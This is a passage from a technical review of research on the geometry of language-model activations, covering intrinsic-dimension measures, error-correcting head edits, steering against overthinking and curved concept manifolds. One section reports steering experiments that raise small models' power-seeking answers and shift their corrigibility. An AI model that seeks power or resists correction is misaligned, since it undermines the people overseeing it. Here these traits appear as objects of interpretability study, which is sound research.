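Li and colleagues find a low dimension for both correct and incorrect answers, so a low dimension alone cannot indicate correct reasoning. Two other studies do relate "intrinsic dimension" to success. One links success to a higher value and the other to a lower value, but neither measures the dimension of a cloud of activations.

The earlier one is Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024), *Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their measure is based on attention, which uses several parallel units called heads. For each token, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point and mixes their vectors in those proportions. Cosentino and Shekkizhar count the weights above 0.1 across all heads in a layer and call the total the intrinsic dimension. A head's weights for each token sum to 1, so each head can contribute at most nine.

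They chose the name because of a theorem about what attention can produce. A mixture of n vectors lies in the region those vectors enclose, which has at most n dimensions. When the outputs of several heads are added, the limit on the dimension of the result is the sum of the limits for each head. The per-token network that follows divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear function in each. The possible number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, and more regions let the network approximate more complicated functions. Cosentino and Shekkizhar therefore expect a higher count to go with better reasoning.

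They tested this on about 300 questions from GSM8K-Zero, a variant of GSM8K, that Llama 3 models had answered incorrectly. They added one to ten solved examples before each question, recorded how much the count changed at the last layer, and had another model judge the new answers. For both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter model, the larger the increase, the more often the new answer was correct. Increases at the first layer did not predict correct answers.

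In a control that replaced the examples with random tokens or shuffled text, the last-layer count rose little or fell, yet the 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered about 40% of the questions it had just answered incorrectly. Much of the improvement can therefore occur without useful examples. The control also doesn't show that a higher count causes the improvement. Relevant examples give the last token more to attend to and also help the model answer, so they could raise both the count and accuracy. Comparing questions with the same number of examples would be a stricter test.

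The count is also only an upper limit on a dimension. If nine tokens with large weights have nearly identical vectors, the region they enclose is almost a single point. Added examples can therefore raise the count even though *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* found that they lower the last-layer dimension. That study measured how activations spread across many questions, while Cosentino and Shekkizhar count how many tokens contribute to one activation.

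### Counting parameters instead of activations

Prasad and colleagues count the trainable numbers that a model needs to learn a task. The idea comes from earlier work on fine-tuning. A model has D parameters, which form one long vector θ₀, but training need not adjust them all separately. It can be restricted to d numbers, θ_d, and a fixed rule P that spreads them over the whole model:

θ = θ₀ + P(θ_d)

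The intrinsic dimension of the task is the smallest d that reaches a chosen accuracy. Prasad and colleagues use LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, instead of a fixed rule. LoRA leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, that contain far fewer numbers than W₀. Making B and A wider, or adding them to more of the weight matrices, raises d.

They wrote the solutions to GSM8K's training problems in 14 styles, including bare answers, short and long explanations, and short programs that an interpreter runs. For each style, they trained Gemma 3 4B with 30 different values of d and recorded the smallest d at which the model reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. They then compared these minimum values with the accuracy of fully trained models on six sets of test problems.

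Programs needed 1.5 million trainable numbers and gave the best overall accuracy, 46%. Long explanations from a larger Gemma model needed 2.1 million and gave 42%, while bare answers needed 5.2 billion and gave 7%. Across all 14 styles, the rank correlation between low dimension and high accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.31 for explanation length. For the smaller Gemma 3 1B, the correlation with dimension was 0.75.

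When half the short explanations used flawed reasoning that led to wrong answers, the dimension rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion, and accuracy fell from 33% to 21%. Prasad and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a small adjustment to the model can capture the rule behind consistent explanations, but the model has to store many exceptions to fit contradictory ones.

This quantity can be large when the activations have few dimensions, and small when they have many. Suppose a network receives points from a 20-dimensional region and has to multiply each by the same unknown constant. Learning the task takes one trainable number, but the outputs fill 20 dimensions. Now suppose it receives 1,000 points along a line, each randomly labelled yes or no. The inputs have one dimension, but the number of parameters the network needs grows with the number of points, because it has to memorise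 the labels. A style of reasoning that is easy to learn could therefore produce activations of high or low dimension.

| | Dimension of an activation cloud | Cosentino and Shekkizhar | Prasad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Coordinates needed to locate an activation | Tokens with an attention weight above 0.1, summed over heads | Trainable numbers needed to reach a set accuracy |
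| How to obtain it | Distances between activations | Attention weights for one token | Repeated fine-tuning |
| Range | Mostly 5 to 40 in language models | Up to nine per head | 0.4 million to 5.2 billion |
| Relation to success | No consistent direction | Higher at the last layer with correct answers | Lower with better generalisation |

Prasad and colleagues draw the same distinction. They describe estimators such as Levina-Bickel as measuring the complexity of the data, and their own method as measuring the complexity of what the model has to learn.

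They acknowledge that their values are also only upper limits, because some other way of restricting the training might need fewer numbers. The 5.2 billion figure exceeds the model's roughly 4 billion parameters because two full-width matrices contain more numbers than the single matrix they modify.

The correlation of 0.93 is partly expected, because both quantities depend on how well a model can do with a given style. Every style has to reach the same 63%, so a model that learns little from a style needs an enormous number of parameters to get there by memorising. The measure mostly separates poor styles from good ones. Among the six styles with a dimension below 3 million, whose overall accuracy ranges from 38% to 46%, the rank correlation falls to about 0.2.

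Written reasoning also doesn't always have the lowest dimension. On puzzles about rotating cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles, answers without written reasoning had the lowest dimension, 0.4 million, and the highest accuracy. This agrees with the general claim of Prasad and colleagues, since the easiest style to learn was again the one that generalised best, but it means the measure is not specific to chains of thought.

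The results of Ma and colleagues and of *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* show no consistent link between the dimension of activation clouds themselves and success. Recording activations from the models that Prasad and colleagues trained on the 14 styles would allow a direct comparison of the two dimensions.

### Right and wrong answers to the same question

REMA compares answers to different questions, so its correct and incorrect groups differ in topic and difficulty before the model writes a word. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues avoid this by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. They work with the output of single attention heads and build a correction method in five steps:

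1. Sample up to eight answers to each training problem, and keep the problems with at least one right and one wrong answer.
2. For each head, average its output over all tokens of the right answers and over all tokens of the wrong ones, and subtract the first average from the second.
3. Stack these differences for all problems and find the k directions that account for most of them, which form the rows of a matrix B.
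4. While the model writes a new answer, measure how far the head's output a has moved along these directions from the average μ for right answers, as ‖B(a − μ)‖².
5. If this score exceeds a threshold set from right answers, subtract some or all of the movement along these directions from a.

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues tested whether the score detects errors on new problems, using four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each attention head, they measured how often a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. Most heads stayed below 0.65, and the signal was concentrated in a few. They read this as evidence that errors are a local drift in particular heads. Some of the best heads may rank highly by chance, because the test compares many heads.

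Correcting the best heads raised accuracy on all four benchmarks in both models. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Gemma 4 E4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.8%, 53.0% | 61.4%, 64.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.0%, 86.7% | 89.9%, 91.3% |
| HumanEval | 56.1%, 60.4% | 56.0%, 60.4% |
| MBPP | 56.2%, 57.4% | 58.7%, 60.4% |

The 95% confidence intervals before and after correction overlap in all eight cases. Both conditions use the same problems, so a paired test could still find a clear difference. The largest gain, on MATH with Llama, comes from the best of six settings tried on that benchmark. One other setting tied with it, and the remaining four scored between 49.2% and 50.2%. On Gemma, an older method that pushes in one fixed direction did almost as well on MATH, at 64.6%, and equally well on GSM8K, but it lowered HumanEval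 to 46.3%.

The method also improved a task with no chain of thought, writing molecules as strings of symbols. With GPT-OSS-20B, it raised the share of chemically valid strings from 50.4% to 54.8%, though the fixed-direction method reached 57.8%. The improvement suggests that the directions reflect something broader than reasoning, such as the difference between good and bad output on whatever task supplied the examples.

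Li, Guruprasad and colleagues describe activations as leaving a manifold of correctness "at the point of error", but they label whole answers, so every token of a wrong answer counts as wrong, including those written before the mistake. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) gives more direct evidence on timing. Correct and incorrect solutions follow similar paths in the early steps and separate late, and activations partway through predict the final result with a score of up to 0.87 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. REMA and the correction method both average over the whole answer, which would shrink a difference confined to the last fifth of the answer to a fifth of its size.

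The experiments also give better evidence for a low-dimensional set of errors than for a low-dimensional set of correct steps. The correction removes movement along k directions and does not restrict the others. Each head's output in Llama-3.1-8B has 128 dimensions, so if k were 4, for example, the region the method treats as correct would still have 124. Right answers might occupy a much smaller part of that region, but the method doesn't measure this or depend on it. Applying the same correction along k random directions in the same heads would show whether even the error directions matter.

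## Flat subspace or curved surface

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues correct errors by moving activations along straight directions, and many other methods for changing a model's behaviour do the same. A straight move stays on a flat surface but leaves a curved one, so experiments that move activations may provide evidence about their geometry. These experiments suggest that particular concepts, such as the days of the week, lie on curves inside small flat subspaces, but they do not establish whether a reasoning model's activations as a whole lie on a flat surface.

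### What a flat manifold adds to linearity

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network stores each concept as a direction in activation space. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation under this hypothesis as a sum,

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_m v_m

where each v is the direction for one concept and each c is the strength of that concept in the current text. Only a few of the strengths differ from zero at any moment. A researcher can then read a concept's strength with a linear function and change it by adding a multiple of v. This second operation is the simplest kind of steering.

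If a reasoning manifold is flat, all the activations a model produces while it reasons lie close to one low-dimensional subspace. The hypothesis alone does not imply this, because reasoning about many subjects could use thousands of concept directions, and no low-dimensional subspace would contain them all.

A flat subspace can also contain a curved surface. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the centre of the circle is in the same plane but corresponds to no day. A small number of principal components is therefore not enough to show that the surface itself is flat. A researcher would also need evidence that points between real activations behave like real activations.

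### Steering away from overthinking

Huang and colleagues argue for a flat manifold in reasoning models. To reduce overthinking, they looked for a direction that separates it from concise reasoning. They sampled 20,000 maths questions and had each model answer each one five times. A question went into the redundant set if all five answers ran past 16,000 tokens without finishing and used words such as "wait" or "alternatively" more than 20 times. It went into the concise set if all five answers took fewer than 1,000 tokens and contained no such words. They kept 500 questions per set for each model.

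The method then has four steps:

1. Average the final-token activations of each set at one layer, subtract the concise average from the redundant one, and scale the result to length 1. This difference of means is the direction r.
2. Run PCA on the activations and keep the leading components. Ten components hold over 70% of the variance.
3. Project r onto the subspace that these components span, and scale it to length 1 again.
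4. While the model writes, replace every activation h, at every layer and token, with h − αr(r·h).

The strength α is the fraction of the activation's component along r that the edit removes. At α = 0.3 the edit removes 30% of the component, and at α = 1 it removes all of it.

Huang and colleagues first tried the method without the projection. On MATH, the token count of a 7-billion-parameter model fell, levelled off, and then rose almost to its starting value once α passed 1.5. The model sometimes wrote endless zeros. They attribute this to "interference noise", the part of r that lies outside the subspace. With the projection, the token count kept falling as α grew. At α = 0.5 it was 77% lower, but accuracy had also dropped. They chose α = 0.3 for this model.

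The four models tested were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how much shorter the four models' answers became.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 71% | 27% | 12% | 11% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 62% | 42% | 24% | 22% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 55% | 29% | 23% | 16% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 41% | 41% | 26% | 19% |

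Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on GSM8K, MATH and AMC, a maths competition for school students. On AIME, another school competition, it changed by −3.4 to +16.7 percentage points, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The direction came only from maths questions, yet it also shortened answers to programming problems and expert-level science questions by 12 to 27% without lowering accuracy.

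Huang and colleagues chose the layer and the strength using results on MATH, so the other benchmarks are a fairer test of the method. The choice of layer strongly affected the results. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a direction from layer 27, the last one, left accuracy at 88.4%. A direction from layer 25 cut the token count further but lowered accuracy to 72.2%.

### From better steering to geometry

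The method clearly shortens answers, but its success is weaker evidence for a flat manifold of overthinking, partly because the two sets of activations differ in several ways at once. The redundant set uses text that stops partway through an answer, just after the word "wait", while the concise set uses text that stops before the answer begins, at the marker that opens the model's thinking. The difference of means therefore also reflects differences in the token, the length of the text, and how hard the model finds the questions.

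Huang and colleagues saw no clear difference between the activations for various hesitation words and chose "wait" for consistency. The contrast between a hesitation word and the opening marker remains. Stopping both kinds of answer at a neutral token, such as a full stop, after the same number of tokens would remove it.

In their plots, the two sets overlap considerably in the early layers and separate clearly only later, which is also puzzling. An activation in the early layers depends mainly on its own token, so "wait" and the opening marker should separate almost perfectly there. Either the plots hide the difference or the activations come from different tokens than those described.

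It is unclear which activations the 70% figure describes. According to the text, the PCA covered both sets, but the plot's caption mentions only the redundant one. If it covered both, the gap between the sets may account for much of the variance, as in the earlier example of algebra and geometry problems, and r would then lie close to the first component and hardly change under the projection. If it covered only the redundant set, the subspace describes how activations vary after the word "wait", and there is no reason to expect r to lie in it. Reporting what share of r's squared length remains after the projection would help distinguish these cases.

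The argument about noise has a gap as well. Huang and colleagues derive the expected squared length of the part of r outside the subspace as

tr[(I − P)Σ], with Σ = C/n₁ + C/n₂

where C is the covariance matrix, P projects onto the subspace, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two sets. In words, this is the variance outside the subspace, divided by the sample size of each set and added up. They call this quantity substantial before the projection. They then say it becomes zero afterwards, because Σ lies mainly inside the subspace. But projecting r changes neither C nor P, so the quantity stays the same. It would be zero only if no variance lay outside the subspace, and up to 30% may lie there.

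The projected direction lies inside the subspace by definition, but the formula suggests that little of the discarded part was noise. Huang and colleagues computed the direction from about 100 activations per set. If the total variance is V and 30% lies outside the subspace, the expected noise there is 0.3V × 2/100 = 0.006V. If the gap between the sets accounts for only a tenth of the variance, its squared length is 0.4V, and the noise is 1.5% of that. If the projection removed much more than this, it removed a real difference between the sets, such as their different final tokens. The derivation omits this possibility because it treats the whole difference as sampling error.

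The rebound at high strength may have a simpler cause than noise. Any α above 1 reverses the component along r, and the edit is repeated at every layer, so with α above 2 the component would grow from one layer to the next. Strengths are also hard to compare between the two directions, because the edit moves an activation by α|r·h|. A direction built from high-variance components probably has a larger r·h, so the same α pushes the activation further. This could explain why the projected direction works at lower strengths, but not why the original direction stops shortening answers at any strength. That difference remains the best evidence that the projection helps.

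The edit also departs from the theory behind it. Huang and colleagues take r and its subspace from one layer but apply r at all of them. The projection keeps r inside that layer's subspace, while the activations at other layers may occupy different subspaces. The edit works even though nothing guarantees that it stays on the supposed manifold at most layers.

All four models, three of which are derived from Qwen, were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and probably learned to write "wait" from it. Their agreement shows that the method works on models trained this way, but hesitation might be structured differently in other reasoning models.

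The experiment identifies a useful subspace, but a further control would show whether that subspace is related to overthinking. A researcher could project r onto ten leading components of activations from ordinary text, match the distance moved, and compare the results. If these components worked equally well, the benefit would come from dropping low-variance directions in general.

### Curves for weekdays and ages

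In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, comparing a straight path with a curved one in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method has the same name as Huang and colleagues' method but makes the opposite assumption, since it moves activations along a fitted curve.

Researchers asked a language model simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same answer to get one centre per answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the centres. They fitted a second curve through the model's output probabilities. Both curves close into loops for weekdays and months, but have two ends for letters and ages.

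If the curves describe the model well, two days that are far apart along one curve should also be far apart along the other. The first two columns of results below give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points in turn along a path from one centre to another, and recorded the outputs. The last two columns show how far these outputs were from the output curve. A lower number means the model behaved more as it does without intervention.

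| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Departure, along the curve | Departure, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-consecutive days, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any single day.

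This comparison favours the curve because the curve passes through the centres for Tuesday and Wednesday, where we would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". A stricter test would leave some centres out of the fit, such as every third age, and check whether the model still answers with the missing ages along the curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, which partly meets this objection. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.78 against 0.23 for letters. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

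Their curves lie within a flat subspace because they reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA before fitting. Their results are therefore compatible with the low linear dimension that Huang and colleagues report, and contradict only the further assumption that straight lines inside the subspace are safe.

### Curves for number distributions

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that varies continuously. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. Varying the standard deviation instead gave another curve.

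They then took activations for a mean of 300 and moved them halfway towards those for a mean of 700. Moving in a straight line gave a mean of 500, but the predicted numbers became much more spread out. Following the curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. An even mixture of the two original distributions would have a standard deviation of about 224, so a wide spread is roughly what you would expect if the straight path blends two predictions instead of shifting one.

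They also trained a linear classifier to separate a mean of 300 from a mean of 350, but it failed on pairs farther from these values, such as 400 and 450. They take this as a sign of curvature, but it is one only if they reset the boundary for each pair. Otherwise, the classifier would fail even on a perfectly straight line, because the boundary would lie between 300 and 350. It would put both 400 and 450 on the same side and score 50%.

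A classifier for all the means at once gives better evidence. Its direction for each mean turned gradually as the mean increased. If the manifold were a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the directions would all lie along a single axis.

The widened predictions may be natural for the model. Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of a list from 300 to 700 partway through. The model's predicted mean moved quickly, but its predictions became wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model thus produces wide predictions without intervention when the evidence changes. The straight path leaves the curve on which the spread is 100, but it may still cross regions that the model reaches naturally.

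### Mixed results for behaviour

Weekdays and means have a known order, which makes a curve easy to fit. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested vaguer traits, such as humour and the tendency to choose power-seeking answers, in small Llama and Phi models. Its method maps activations into a space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, moves them in a straight line there, and maps them back, which produces a curved path in the original space.

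For traits measured with multiple-choice questions, the curved method changed the models' answers more than the straight direction did in seven of eight comparisons. In the Llama model, for instance, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for the straight direction. For tone in free text, the straight direction did better in four of eight comparisons, the curved method did better in three, and one was a tie. On rudeness in the Llama model, the straight direction raised the score by 85.7 points out of 100 and the curved method by 26.1.

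The better method for a given trait could differ between models. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the straight direction did slightly better in Llama, by 21 points to 17, while the curved method did far better in Phi, by 93.4 to 2.1. The trait alone therefore cannot determine which method works better.

Raval and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence, the ratio of the distance along a learned surface to the straight-line distance between two points. They report ratios far from 1 and reject flatness on that basis. But in their definition, the numerator is a length in activation space, while the denominator is a distance between an autoencoder's compressed codes for the activations. A flat sheet would give a ratio of 3 everywhere if the autoencoder shrank it to a third of its size. Unless they matched the two scales, the spread of the ratios is better evidence of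 curvature than their distance from 1, though uneven stretching could also produce that spread.

Their explanation for the method's success also involves clustering, which is different from curvature. They divided one set of activations into clusters and found that the best steering direction differed between clusters. A flexible method can adapt to separate clusters even if each is flat.

### Testing named shapes

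Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare several shapes rather than just a curve and a line. They gave models short passages that described, for example, three people's birthdays or how often each person waters the plants, followed by a question. For each candidate shape, they calculated how far apart the dates or durations should be. For example, 31 December and 1 January are next to each other on a circle but at opposite ends of a line. They then looked for a linear projection of the activations into three dimensions that reproduced these distances, and scored it on held-out examples.

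The experiments covered eight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and eight tasks. The best fit was a circle for dates, a semicircle for historical events from the twentieth century, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale for durations. When the questions were about seasons, the same dates formed clusters. In 56 of the 64 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting shape was the most common one for that task. Four of the eight exceptions came from one task, which asked who was born in a cold or warm month.

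This is the broadest agreement across model families among the curvature studies, but Tiblias and colleagues can rank only the shapes they supply, and they note that the scores are often close. A projection can also ignore most of the activation, so if a model stored dates on a line in one direction and on a circle in two others, both shapes would fit. Not every concept was curved, as a line fit durations and frequencies best. Tiblias and colleagues warn that their durations were spaced logarithmically, which may have produced the logarithmic scale they found.

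A further experiment added noise to activations for dates in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Noise in the plane containing the circle lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect, so the model uses that plane. But the noise spread in all directions within the plane, so the experiment does not show that the circular arrangement matters.

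A geographical task allows a more direct comparison of flat and curved shapes. A sphere fitted the activations that represent cities better than a flat map did in all three models tested.

The papers reporting curvature are not all independent. Wurgaft et al., Sarfati et al. and Bhalla et al. come largely from one company, Goodfire, share many authors, and rely mainly on Llama models. Raval et al. and Tiblias et al. come from separate groups.

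### Describing a curve with straight directions

Researchers often describe activations with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a long list of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of a few of them. They build in the linear representation hypothesis, so they show what happens when one describes a curve with straight directions.

Bhalla and colleagues replace the hypothesis with a more general one, in which an activation is a sum of points on several surfaces, one for each concept. The original hypothesis is the special case where every surface is a straight ray. If a surface is a circle, two directions are enough to span it. An autoencoder could therefore use the same two or three directions for every day of the week and vary their strengths to encode each day's position on the circle.

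They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, in various sizes, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the types found the compact solution. The autoencoders covered each curve with many directions, each active over a short stretch. On the curve for years, some directions responded to a decade and others to the last digit, becoming active every ten years. Adding directions kept improving the reconstruction well past the number needed to span the curve.

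An autoencoder can thus reproduce a curve accurately without revealing its shape, because no single direction shows that Monday and Tuesday are neighbours. Counting active directions would also overstate the dimension, since a curve with one intrinsic dimension, in a plane with two linear dimensions, might use a dozen directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that the angle between two directions was a poor guide to whether they belonged to the same curve. Looking at which directions become active together and which exclude each other was more informative.

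They describe their use of the word "manifold" as partly a convention and "partly hope". In practice, they mean curved, low-dimensional structures that activations seem to lie near. Whether these structures meet the mathematical definition is an open problem.

### From single concepts to reasoning

For each of these curves, the researchers varied one concept, such as the day, and averaged over or held constant most of the rest. Wurgaft and colleagues say they chose simple concepts that appear directly in the output, and that more abstract ones may need a different description. Sarfati and colleagues limit their claims to numerical settings. A model working through a proof tracks many quantities at once, and most of them have no known order along which to fit a curve.

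If the sum-of-surfaces model is right, curves for single concepts affect the geometry of the full set of activations. Suppose each activation is the sum of one point from each of 20 circles, each circle lies in its own plane, and the points' positions vary independently. The activations then have an intrinsic dimension of 20 and a linear dimension of 40.

Anderson's science questions had a much larger gap, with 237 linear dimensions and an intrinsic estimate of 15 to 25. Circles alone would not produce a gap this large. Either the data contain curves that each bend through ten or more directions, like the closed curve at the start of this report, or the intrinsic estimate is far too low. The tests on simulated clouds make the second explanation at least as plausible as the first.

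### When a flat approximation is good enough

Even on a curved surface, a straight line works over short distances. If a curve has radius R, its curvature is κ = 1/R. For two points a distance s apart along the curve, the middle of the straight line between them misses the curve by about

κs²/8

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the error. Moving straight ahead from one point, as most steering methods do, gives an error four times as large, about κs²/2 after a distance s.

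The table applies this to seven days spaced evenly on a circle, using exact values instead of the approximation.

| Move | Length of the curved path relative to the straight one | Largest miss, as a share of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.03 | 10% |
| Two days | 1.15 | 38% |
| Three days | 1.38 | 78% |

The straight line from Monday to Tuesday stays near the circle, but the one from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where all seven days are about equally far away. This fits the jumbled answers Wurgaft and colleagues saw on their straight paths.

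Whether a miss matters depends on how much activations normally scatter around the curve. Suppose the curve is a circle of radius 10, with a typical scatter of 1 in the direction of the miss. A straight line between two points stays within the scatter if the points are up to about 9 apart, but a push along the tangent from one point stays within it only up to a distance of about 4.5. Beyond those distances, the model receives activations unlike any it normally produces.

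Raval and colleagues found the same pattern on artificial data, where they could set the curvature. They placed two groups of points on spheres of different sizes and tried to move one group towards the other. The straight and curved methods performed about equally well on large spheres, but on small ones the straight method pushed points far off the surface, and the gap widened as the push grew stronger.

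This explains why success with a straight direction is weak evidence of flatness. A modest push along a gently curved surface would succeed too. Without an estimate of the curvature, it is hard to tell whether the push in Huang and colleagues' experiment was modest. At α = 0.3, each edit removes less than a third of the component along r, but the edit is repeated at every layer. After ten layers, less than 3% of what the first layer contributed along r would remain.

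A flat approximation is enough for reading a value from an activation, however curved the surface is, because reading requires only that different values be separable. Sarfati and colleagues used linear functions to identify the mean of a list from a single activation with 87 to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, even though the activations lie on a curve. Curvature does matter for steering over long distances and for measuring how similar two activations are, because both depend on the path between activations.

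The formula for the miss also suggests a way to test reasoning activations for curvature without fitting a curve. A researcher would take many pairs of activations from the same kind of problem and measure the distance from each pair's midpoint to the nearest real activation. Midpoints of random pairs lie nearer the centre of any cloud, so the test needs a baseline, which would come from repeating the measurement on a simulated flat cloud with the same covariance. The two sets of distances should match if the real surface is flat. If it is curved, the real midpoints should miss by more than the baseline, and for fairly close pairs the miss should grow with the square of the distance between them.
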